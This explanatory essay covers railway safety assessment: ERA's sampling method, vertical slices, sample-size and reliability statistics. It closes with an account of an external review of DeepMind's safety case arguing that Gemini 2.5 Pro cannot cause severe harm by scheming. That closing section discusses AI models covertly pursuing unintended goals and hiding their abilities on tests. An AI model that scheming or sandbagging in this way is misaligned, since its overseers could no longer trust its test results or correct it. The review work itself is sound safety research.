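*Working method of the Assessment Body* (Recommendation for Use 01), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), describes one way to reach a judgement from a sample. The cooperation group for EU assessment bodies accepted it in June 2019. ERA wrote the method for those bodies, but a rail assessor can work in the same way.

The group needed a common method because assessment bodies disagreed about how thorough an assessment should be. Some examined selected parts of a company's risk management in detail. Others checked only that the company had gone through each step and left the technical questions to the rail assessor. Authorities could not rely on these shallower reports without making further checks.

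To understand the change, the assessor first reads the full description of the system, including its connections to other systems and companies. The assessor also needs to know which safety processes the company uses, who does what (including subcontractors), and how competent the company's risk experts are.

The assessor then writes a plan that covers every step of the company's risk management, some in more depth than others. The assessor chooses what to examine most closely from their own view of the risks, regardless of the company's ratings. An assessor who relied on those ratings would tend to skip any serious hazard that the company had wrongly rated as minor. ERA expects the assessor to look closely at weaknesses in the company's organisation, mistakes in how it applied the risk process, and any hazard that could lead to a collision, a derailment or another well-known type of railway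 accident.

For the highest risks, the assessor takes vertical slices, each of which follows one selected hazard through every step from identification to control. The assessor might find that the company spotted the hazard and chose a sensible control, but never put that control in the maintenance manual.

Assessors usually examine medium and low risks less closely, and decide for themselves how far to check them. In the trackside example, a supplier might rate the risk as low when units wrongly report locked points as unlocked, because this only stops the trains. But if it happened every day, staff might get used to overriding the warning.

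ERA expects the assessor to check that every hazard in the company's record has an owner, and that the owner has either controlled it or passed it to another company with that company's written agreement. The assessor therefore combines this shallow check of all the hazards with a deep check of a few.

The assessor reports problems to the company promptly, by telephone if necessary, and confirms them in writing. Each problem goes into a history log with a priority and stays there until the company has resolved it. If the company rejects a finding, the assessor lists it in the final report as an open issue. The report must also include the assessor's opinion, a summary of the plan and the limits of the assessment. A specific statement such as "we examined the derailment hazard at two of the six depots" is more useful to an operator than "we found the monitoring adequate".

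### Why the assessor may check less than everything

According to ERA, neither EU law nor the inspection standard requires the assessor to review every result. Checking only some results is acceptable even for the highest risks, as long as the samples and slices give the assessor confidence in the system. The company remains responsible for the complete analysis, and an assessor who repeated all of it would have less time for the hazards that could derail a train.

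ERA gives no figure for how much to check. The amount depends on the system's complexity and novelty, the seriousness of the risks, and the quality of the company's safety culture. This is sensible, but it means two competent assessors could stop at different points and both say they were confident.

The assessor need not show the company the detailed strategy because, according to ERA, the company might then concentrate its work on the areas that interest the assessor. For example, if a railway knew that the assessor would check only the northern depot's records, it could tidy those and neglect the other five depots. The company still knows the practical arrangements, which go in separate documents. Afterwards, an authority or another assessment body that needs the full plan to rely on the report can obtain it with the company's permission.

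### A vertical slice through a monitoring claim

ERA's method covers changes to the railway, so its slices end once the company has put the control in place, but a slice through a monitoring claim has to continue into the service records.

Suppose the railway reports six dangerous failures of trackside units in five years. The supplier's claimed rate allows eight on average, so the claim looks sound. The assessor picks the hazard of a unit reporting "locked" when the points are loose, and follows it through:

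1. The hazard record names the three-monthly gauge test as the control.
2. The depot's test instruction describes the test correctly.
3. The assessor picks one unit at a busy junction and reads its test history. In March of the third year, a technician wrote that it reported "locked" with the gauge in place, and replaced it the same day.
4. The matching fault record has the code "no effect on trains", which a planner in the office chose because no train was delayed.
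5. The railway's software counts everything with that code as a safe failure.
6. The reliability engineer, who reviews only dangerous failures, never saw the case.

Each of these documents looks satisfactory by itself. The technician did the test, the depot replaced the unit, and the engineer reviewed every failure on the list. An assessor who read all the test instructions one day and all the engineer's reviews the next could easily miss the wrong code, because it shows only when someone follows a single failure through the documents.

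It also helps to run a slice backwards. The assessor could pick a returned unit from the shelf in the repair workshop and look for it in the failure count. This can reveal failures that nobody recorded, which a slice starting from the records cannot find.

The slice includes one dangerous failure with the wrong code. The assessor cannot tell from the slice whether the planner made this mistake once or 50 times.

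### Judgement-based and random sampling

To find out how common the mistake is, the assessor has to open more of the 300 fault records. The assessor can choose the records that seem most likely to contain a serious problem, which is called judgement-based sampling, or use random sampling, for example by numbering the records from 1 to 300 and having a computer pick from them.

Assessors who know where to look find problems faster by choosing records themselves than by sampling at random. Suppose 15 of the 300 records have the wrong code, and 12 of those come from one depot with 40 records, where the planner is new. An assessor who suspects that depot and opens ten of its records has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Ten records chosen at random from the whole file give about a 41 per cent chance.

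But the ten records from the suspect depot give the assessor almost no information about the other 260. On average, three of the ten would be wrong. Applying that rate to the whole file would give 90 wrong codes, six times the true number. If the assessor had instead suspected a depot with no errors, ten correct records would have been falsely reassuring. Only random sampling supports a numerical statement about the unopened records, because it gives every record the same chance of selection.

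ERA says a vertical slice is meant to check a "representative cross-sectional slice" of the results. A slice can represent all the steps of the process, but an assessor who picks the most dangerous hazards has not picked typical ones. If the assessor finds problems in two of five slices, the report should therefore not conclude that 40 per cent of hazards have problems.

A random sample also needs less secrecy. The railway can know exactly how the assessor will select records, as long as it cannot predict which ones will be selected or change them afterwards.

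### The numbers for 300 records

If 15 of the 300 records have the wrong code, a random sample of 54 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The easiest way to work this out is to calculate the chance of missing them all.

The first record drawn has a correct code with a probability of 285/300. If it does, 284 of the remaining 299 are correct, so the probability for the second is 284/299. The assessor multiplies 54 of these fractions together:

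285/300 × 284/299 × … × 232/247 = 0.047

The chance of missing every error is thus 4.7 per cent, and the chance of drawing at least one is 95.3 per cent. In general, for N records of which D are wrong, and a sample of n:

P(at least one error) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Spreadsheets have a function for it.

The sample size depends heavily on how many errors the assessor wants to be able to catch:

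| Wrong codes among the 300 records | Random sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 28 |
| 15 | 54 |
| 5 | 135 |
| 1 | 285 |

The size of the file matters much less. In a file of 30,000 records with the same 5 per cent error rate, a sample of 59 would still be enough. This makes "check 10 per cent" a poor rule. In the file of 300 records, it would mean checking 30, which gives only about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one error. In the file of 30,000, it would mean checking 3,000, which is far more than necessary.

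If all 54 sampled records are correct, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 15 of the 300 are wrong, because with 15 or more errors the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 5 per cent. The sample size shows how thorough the search for errors was. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, counts it as a fallacy to support a claim by citing a lack of contrary evidence, unless the argument also cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for that evidence.

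Knowing that fewer than 15 dangerous failures are hidden under the wrong code may not be enough, because another 14 would raise the railway's count from six to 20. The assessor should decide before drawing the sample how many hidden failures would change the verdict. If five would, the assessor needs to open 135 records, and it might be quicker to read every record with the code "no effect on trains".

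The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every wrong code they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one in the sample of 54 falls from 95 to about 76 per cent.

### What one error should trigger

Suppose the assessor opens the 54 records and finds one dangerous failure coded as safe. Having the railway correct that record would not be enough, because one error in 54 suggests about six in the whole file, and the assessor can now say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 24 records are wrong.

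The assessor should tell the railway at once, since the same fault may be present in units still in use. The next step is usually to find out why the planner chose that code. If it was because no train was delayed, other planners may have reasoned the same way. The railway can list every record with that code and compare each with the technician's notes. This finds the dangerous failures, whereas a larger random sample mainly improves the estimate of how many there are.

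A wider random sample makes more sense if nobody can find a cause, or if the assessor wants to check that the railway has found all the errors. To be 95 per cent confident that the file has fewer than 15 wrong codes despite finding one, the assessor would have needed a planned sample of 83 records with no more than one wrong. Opening another 29 records after seeing the first result gives slightly less assurance. If the file has 15 wrong codes, an assessor who passes a clean sample of 54, and extends to 83 after a single error, will wrongly pass it about 7 per cent of the time, which is more than the 5 per cent that 95 per cent confidence allows. The assessor can avoid this by fixing the rule for extending the sample in advance and allowing for it in the sample size.

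If there is no time or access for either, the assessor can give a qualified verdict. The assessor should state what they found and which claim it affects, for example, "One of 54 randomly chosen records showed a dangerous failure coded as safe, so the railway's count does not yet support the claimed failure rate." This reports the problem honestly but leaves any other wrong codes in the file, so it should be the last resort.

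In ERA's method, the assessor may change the plan's priorities when problems emerge. The Ministry of Defence's audit manual for defence organisations similarly lets auditors follow an "audit thread", a trail of evidence that leads beyond the original scope. The manual tells auditors to consider what sample size they need to support a finding, but its passage on gathering evidence specifies only "appropriate sampling". The audit ends in one of four ratings (unsatisfactory, limited, moderate or substantial assurance), but readers also need to know how many records the auditors opened.

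### The current inspection standard

ERA bases its permission to sample on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The current edition, the third, was published in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, gives the date as 27 March and allows inspection bodies three years to move to the new edition (*ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*). Another accreditation body, IAS, will stop recognising accreditation to the 2012 edition on 27 March 2029 (IAS, 2026).

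The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 still allows sampling, but the inspection body must now set a sampling plan and method when sampling affects the validity of the outcome. The plan "should" use statistical methods where appropriate, so random sampling is recommended but not required, and vertical slices remain acceptable. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Australia's accreditation body, NATA, summarises these and the other changes clause by clause.

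The inspection body must also record how and when it sampled, who did the sampling, and any departure from the plan. If two of the 54 chosen fault records are missing, for example, the assessor should record this and try to find out why, rather than quietly take the next two in the file, because the reason may matter.

The inspection body must also have methods for verifying that information from other parties, including the client, is sound enough for its intended use. This matters for monitoring because nearly all the data come from the organisation under assessment. The assessor could check a few of the fault records against the technicians' own notebooks or the parts on the workshop shelf.

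### How far assessors agree

If the verdict depends on judgement, it matters whether another assessor would have reached the same verdict. The Ministry of Defence's manual states that following its audit principles enables auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions, but it gives no data for this. It also tells auditors on the same team to agree their findings before the closing meeting. This is reasonable for the organisation receiving the report, but it means the reader cannot see whether the auditors disagreed.

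Greenwell and colleagues provide some of the little evidence available. Two of them independently read three real safety cases and marked all the reasoning they considered faulty. They then compared their marks and agreed on which ones identified real fallacies.

| Safety case | Length of the part reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different flaws in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
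| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Across the three cases, the reviewers found 45 different flaws, of which both found only eight. In the first case, one faulty inference appeared repeatedly. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A stopped after the first few. Agreement is still low if that inference is counted once, which leaves 15 different flaws, of which both reviewers found only that one. Each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous, with no overlap.

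The reviewers agreed more closely on overall quality. Both found the waste storage case the most convincing of the three. In the whole-airspace case, both noticed that the argument treated each region separately and did not cover what happens when an aircraft passes from one controller to another. An assessor using vertical slices should watch for the same kind of gap, because every slice may be sound even if nobody has examined how the hazards interact.

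The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten flaws, or 40 per cent. If B also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, and B found eight, there were about 20 in total, six more than the pair found. This assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find. In practice, some are harder to see, so the true total is likely to be higher.

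The study is too small to show how often professional assessors disagree. It had two reviewers, who were not experts in air traffic or radioactive waste, and it was designed to collect fallacies rather than measure agreement. The reviewers judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one reader for an important argument.

How a review team divides its work determines whether it can learn how reliable its judgements are. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that an AI model cannot secretly work against its developers. Two team members each reviewed a separate branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Each branch therefore had a second reader, but one who had already seen the first reader's findings. The team could have measured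 agreement by having both members review the same branch independently.

### How well reviewers find planted flaws

Two assessors can miss the same flaw, so their agreement does not show that they are right. A better test is to plant known flaws in a safety argument and count how many the reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would pick out the fallacious arguments from a set. Some participants would have a list of common fallacies to help them. The paper describes the plan but gives no results.

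There appears to be no published figure for how often assessors find planted flaws in safety arguments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little research on whether safety case methods work. The main study they identified relied on existing literature and interviews. They blame the shortage partly on companies being unable to share safety cases, and on the cost of the research. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested experimentally whether notation affects how people structure an argument, not whether reviewers can find the faults in it.

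There are good reasons to expect reviewers to miss things. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that a safety case can run to hundreds of pages, that reviewers often have to dig the argument out of it, and that authors may assume the reviewer knows the system as well as they do. The study also had four AI language models review safety cases, and found them useful as assistants but not ready to replace people, because they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may do better.

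Safety assessors could borrow a design from machine learning research. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiments from published papers and plants a realistic flaw in each to test whether AI models can detect it. To check that the flaws are fair, human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one, or answer "unclear". They are then told the flaw and judge whether it is valid and consequential. Comparing two versions is easier than real assessment, where the assessor sees only one version and does not know whether it contains a flaw.

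Accreditation provides a partial check on individual assessors. According to NATA, the new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires someone to observe each inspector at work, unless there is enough other evidence that the inspector is still competent. An observer can see whether the inspector follows the method, but may miss the same flaws as the inspector. An assessment body could test how many errors assessors find by changing ten codes in an old set of fault records and giving the set to several of them. If they found five of the ten on average, the body would know to use the 76 per cent figure for a sample of 54 rather than the 95 per cent figure.

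## Would the monitoring reveal that a safety claim is false?

Even an accurate failure count may be too small to show whether a claim is true. The railway with 200 trackside units reported six dangerous failures in five years. A fleet exactly at the supplier's limit of one per million hours would average eight in that time. But a fleet whose true rate was 25 per cent above the limit would average ten, and would still have six or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. An assessor can calculate how many operating hours are needed to support the claim, and how likely the railway's alarm is to go off if the claim is false.

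### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no failures. Suppose units fail independently at a constant rate λ. If we divide T hours into n short intervals, the chance of a failure in each interval is λT/n, so the chance of no failures in T hours is (1 − λT/n)^n. This approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter.

For a confidence level C, the assessor wants a fleet at the claimed limit to have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives the necessary exposure, meaning the amount of operation to observe:

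T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0), or 1.9 years of operation for the 200-unit fleet. At 99 per cent confidence, it takes 4.6 million hours, or 2.9 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence in a safety claim does not mean the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true.

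Each failure increases the operating time needed to support the claim. With one failure, the railway would need 4.7 million hours, or about three years. Over its actual five years (8 million hours), the claim could be supported at 95 per cent confidence with at most three failures. Six failures in that time support only a limit of about 1.5 per million hours. The record is compatible with the supplier's claim but does not demonstrate it, and an assessor should object to a safety case that treats compatibility as demonstration.

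### The proven-in-use figures for cars

ISO 26262 uses the same calculation for "proven in use" arguments, which rest on service history. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the formula from Part 8 of the standard:

service hours = mean time to failure × χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2

Here f is the number of failures and χ² is a value from the chi-squared distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate. With no failures, the formula reduces to the one above.

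The automotive standard requires 70 per cent confidence, so showing that a component meets a limit of one failure per 10 million hours takes 12 million failure-free hours. For the same rate, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires 30 million hours at 95 per cent confidence or 46 million at 99 per cent. A component exactly at the limit would pass the automotive test 30 per cent of the time.

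If the limit for ASIL D is one failure per billion hours, the automotive formula gives 1.2 billion hours of operation. The 400,000 cars with electric power steering together run for 120 million hours a year, so they would take ten years to reach that total. At 95 per cent confidence, they would take 25 years.

The assessor also has to ask which hours and failures the manufacturer counted. Analog Devices points out that some parts sit in storage as spares, that redundancy can hide a failure, and that people often don't report faults that have minor consequences or disappear by themselves. All of these make a record look better than it should.

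### When some failures go unreported

The reporting fraction is the share of relevant events that the monitoring records and classifies correctly. If it is a quarter, the railway needs 12 million hours, or 7.5 years, without a report to support the same claim, four times as long as if the fraction were one. If it is zero, the record will never show an event, however many occur.

The reporting fraction also determines whether an alarm works. Suppose the railway reviews the claimed rate whenever it gets three reports of dangerous failures in a year, and the true rate is ten times the claim. The fleet runs for 1.6 million hours a year, so it has an average of 16 dangerous failures a year. If a quarter of them are reported, the railway gets an average of 4 reports a year, compared with 0.4 if the claim were true.

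The number of reports varies from year to year. For independent events with an average of m, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The alarm stays silent if there are zero, one or two reports. With an average of 4:

- P(0) = e^(−4) = 0.018
- P(1) = 4 × e^(−4) = 0.073
- P(2) = 8 × e^(−4) = 0.147

These add up to 0.238, so the probability that the alarm goes off is about 76 per cent. With an average of 0.4, the three terms are 0.670, 0.268 and 0.054. They add up to 0.992, so the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 per cent a year.

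A quiet year is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fleet ten times worse than the claim would have one about 24 per cent of the time. It would have two in a row only 6 per cent of the time. Even when the alarm works, it comes late, because about 12 dangerous failures have happened by the third report.

With full reporting, the averages are 16 and 1.6. The same alarm would almost certainly catch the bad fleet, but it would also go off in 22 per cent of years when the claim is true. Raising the threshold to six reports would reduce false alarms to 0.6 per cent of those years and still catch the bad fleet 99.9 per cent of the time.

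| True rate compared with the claim | Chance of an alarm in a year: quarter reported, threshold three | All reported, threshold three | All reported, threshold six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.8% | 22% | 0.6% |
| Twice | 5% | 62% | 11% |
| Five times | 32% | 99% | 81% |
| Ten times | 76% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The assessor should therefore ask what reporting fraction the railway assumed when it set the threshold. If reporting improves and the threshold stays at three, the railway will get more alarms even if the units haven't changed. The table also shows that a failure rate of only twice the claim is hard to detect. Even with every failure reported, the alarm at six would miss it in about nine years out of ten.

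To estimate the reporting fraction, the assessor can check how many of the returned units with dangerous faults on the workshop shelf appear in the failure count. If an engineer finds 20 such units and five of them are in the count, the fraction is about a quarter. But 20 units is a small sample, and the true fraction could be from about 9 to 49 per cent. The chance that the alarm would catch the tenfold error is then between 18 and 98 per cent, so the assessor cannot yet conclude that the alarm works.

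If only a quarter of failures were reported, the railway's six reported failures would imply about 24 actual failures in five years, three times what the claim allows.

### What the calculation assumes

All these figures depend on a constant failure rate. If the relays in the trackside units wear out after ten years, a clean record for the first two years is weak evidence of how they will perform in the eleventh. The assessor can plot failures against the age of the units to see whether the rate is rising, though a small fleet may have too few failures to show a trend.

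The failures must also be independent. Suppose they come in groups of four, because a hot week damages several units at once. A fleet at the claimed limit would still average three failures in 3 million hours, but they would come from an average of only 0.75 hot weeks. Its chance of having no failures in that time would be e^(−0.75), or 47 per cent, rather than 5 per cent, so the 1.9 failure-free years the railway wanted would provide very little evidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

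Software can have the same problem, since a program may handle one kind of input perfectly for years and then fail on every input of another kind. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They propose including the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation, which is better than ignoring the doubt but still requires the assessor to put a number on it.

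Finally, the system and its use must stay the same. If the supplier changes the units' software in the third year, the earlier hours belong to a different product. If the railway doubles the number of trains, vibration may loosen parts that used to stay tight. Combining the hours from before and after such a change assumes that it made no difference to safety, which is often what the assessor needs to find out.

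### Why very low rates stay out of reach

A limit of one failure per million hours is modest. The Cambrian signalling specification required roughly one per billion hours. At that limit, the 200 trackside units would need to run for a combined 3 billion hours without failure, which would take about 1,900 years.

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a million failure-free hours, there is a 50 per cent chance of another million. An observer who wants a 50 per cent chance of another billion failure-free hours has to watch the system run without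 failing for a billion hours first.

Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system is required to have a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours, but there is time to test it for only 1,000. They found that an observer could conclude after the test that the system met this requirement only if they had almost believed it beforehand.

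Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Testers of a command and control system had raised its average time between failures to 289 hours after 6,380 hours of testing, and to 1,054 hours after 74,364 hours. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable, because testers find and fix the most frequent faults first. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and showing that it has not takes another long run without failures.

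People have cited the paper as proof of a fixed limit on what an assessor can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set one, and that what an assessor can support depends on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence. They also argue that safety cases should keep using probabilities even though very low ones are so hard to demonstrate, because a calculation is useful even when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak.

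Monitoring can still expose some false claims at these levels. If a claimed rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours were true, the chance of a failure in the first million hours would be one in 1,000, so an assessor who sees one should doubt the claim. But if the true rate is ten times the claim, the 200 units would have a failure only about once in 60 years, and monitoring for failures would almost certainly miss the error, however good the reporting.

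### Adding evidence from before service

An assessor who needs more confidence than service data can give must also use earlier evidence, such as tests, design analysis and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The assessor expresses their initial beliefs as a "prior", which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the service data. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when there are few failures the result depends heavily on it.

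Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the trackside units fail no more than once per 10 million hours. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the service data are taken into account.

If there have been no failures, the worst case puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one per 10 million hours. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the claimed limit of one per million, because that is where a fleet that breaks the claim is most likely to have a clean record. After T million failure-free hours, the confidence that the claim is true is:

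0.9 × e^(−0.1T) / (0.9 × e^(−0.1T) + 0.1 × e^(−T))

The assessor's confidence reaches 95 per cent after 0.83 million hours, or about six months of fleet operation, compared with 1.9 years without the earlier evidence. An assessor who was only 10 per cent sure at the start would need 5.7 million hours, or 3.6 years, to reach the same confidence.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A study by RAND, an American research institute, had found that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Strigini (2021) equates that to 100 cars driving non-stop for 12.5 years. Zhao and colleagues needed only 69 million miles if they started out 90 per cent confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human, but 476 million if they started out 10 per cent confident.

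The assessor should therefore examine the initial belief as closely as the service data. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as safe as their makers expected. Few companies are likely to have good records of this. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that a safety assessment made before operation can be badly wrong.

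A death also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. Supporting a limit of about four deaths per billion miles after one death takes 243 million miles under the classical calculation and 3.9 billion under the conservative one, even with 90 per cent initial confidence. The worst-case prior assumes that a good car is almost certain not to cause a death, so a single death counts heavily against the car.

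Poor records can hide this effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. An assessor who knows only that the monitor has failed once can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough failure-free operation, but one who starts with the same beliefs and knows which kind of failure it was may never regain it. Leaving out a detail can make the conclusion too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious.

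The method can also carry evidence over from one setting to another. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. For the trackside units, this suggests that hours from another railway deserve some credit, but far less than full credit.

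Another answer is to claim less at first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a million hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running another million without failure, but a 91 per cent chance of running another 100,000. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose introducing a new system in stages, with safe operation at each stage supporting the next. This suits monitoring because somebody has to look at the results before the fleet can grow. It also makes under-reporting more dangerous, because every missed failure helps to justify a larger fleet.

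### Signs that come before failures

When dangerous failures are too rare to count, the railway can monitor leading signs, which are events or conditions that tend to come before such failures. One kind is a near miss, such as a relay that sticks for a moment but releases in time.

Suppose there are ten near misses for every dangerous failure, and the railway records all of both. It should expect 16 near misses a year if the claim is true and 32 if the true rate is twice the claimed rate. An alarm set at 27 near misses a year would have an 83 per cent chance of detecting the doubled rate, compared with 11 per cent for the alarm set at six dangerous failures. If the claim is true, the near-miss alarm would go off in only 0.7 per cent of years.

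Near misses give warning of dangerous failures only if the two rise and fall together. If water gets into the units and makes them fail without sticking first, the near-miss count will stay at 16 while the danger grows. The assessor should ask for evidence from real failures. In the file with three failures, two units had overheated but the third had not, so monitoring temperature would have given no warning of the third. The assessor should also check how many units showed the sign and never failed, because a sign that appears in every unit does not show which ones will fail.

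Reporting has to be steady too. Without any change in the units, a poster in the depot asking for more near-miss reports could double the count in a month, and a manager who blames technicians for them could halve it. An assessor can compare the reports with automatic records, if there are any, before drawing conclusions from a trend.

Companies that test self-driving cars on the road count disengagements, which are the times a human driver takes over from the car. The count is a tempting but poor leading indicator of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider its trend useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Disengagements might fall because the car has improved, or because the drivers have come to trust it and intervene later. In the second case, the count would fall as the tests became more dangerous.

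Broken assumptions are another leading sign, and often a better one, because it doesn't take many to cast doubt on a claim. The supplier's calculation is based on a cabinet temperature below 50°C, so a single reliable reading of 58°C in a trackside cabinet is enough to undermine the calculation for that unit.

For cases like this, Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious approach, which is to estimate how likely the assumption is to hold and count the system as failing whenever it does not. This may be too harsh for a cabinet that is slightly too warm for an hour, but a supplier that wants a better figure has to produce evidence. If 20 of the 200 cabinets exceed 50°C, the supplier's calculation covers only the units in the other 180, and the supplier has to cool the 20 cabinets or show that their units can stand the heat.

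## What have outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases examined so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders have tested these models for years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4. But few external assessors have reviewed a developer's whole argument that a model is safe, and fewer still have seen how the developer monitors the model in use.

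### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind claims that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm this way when the company uses it internally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months.

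Most of the paper's authors belong to the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, and one is from the nonprofit SaferAI. Another is Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 1991 interim version of Def Stan 00-56. Some of the team had not worked on a safety case before.

The reviewers worked from published documents, mainly the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card, which summarises Gemini 2.5 Pro and its test results. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not see any hazard analysis behind the case, or any detailed account of who would use the model and who would oversee it.

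DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) to cause severe harm. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supports the first claim with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with the model's results on test tasks.

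### How the reviewers used Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, is a method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and a doubt that could undermine part of it is called a "defeater". In the lift example, "the contact may stick closed" is a defeater for the claim that the car never leaves a floor with its doors open.

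The reviewers applied the method in several steps:

1. Each person read the case alone and wrote down their doubts.
2. The team asked what decision the case supported, what system it covered and how long it would stay valid.
3. They checked the logic of every step and listed the defeaters.
4. They drew their own model of the system and worked out for themselves how it could cause severe harm.
5. They weighed the evidence for the main claims.
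6. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

The reviewers weighed test results by asking whether they would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a stealth test 95 per cent of the time, and a model hiding its ability would fail 90 per cent of the time. A failure then hardly favours either explanation. The reviewers gave DeepMind's tests one of five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought numbers like these would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The two people who did the grading found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the grades were not directly useful.

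Many of the problems were already visible on the first reading, once the team combined its notes. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. An early check like this would be a sensible first stage for any future review.

### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths,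 or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind's argument starts by comparing the model to an employee. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In response, the reviewers cite two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software error sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

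CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Because neither accident involved concealment, both are stronger evidence against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", than against the narrower claim in its text, which covers only harm through scheming.

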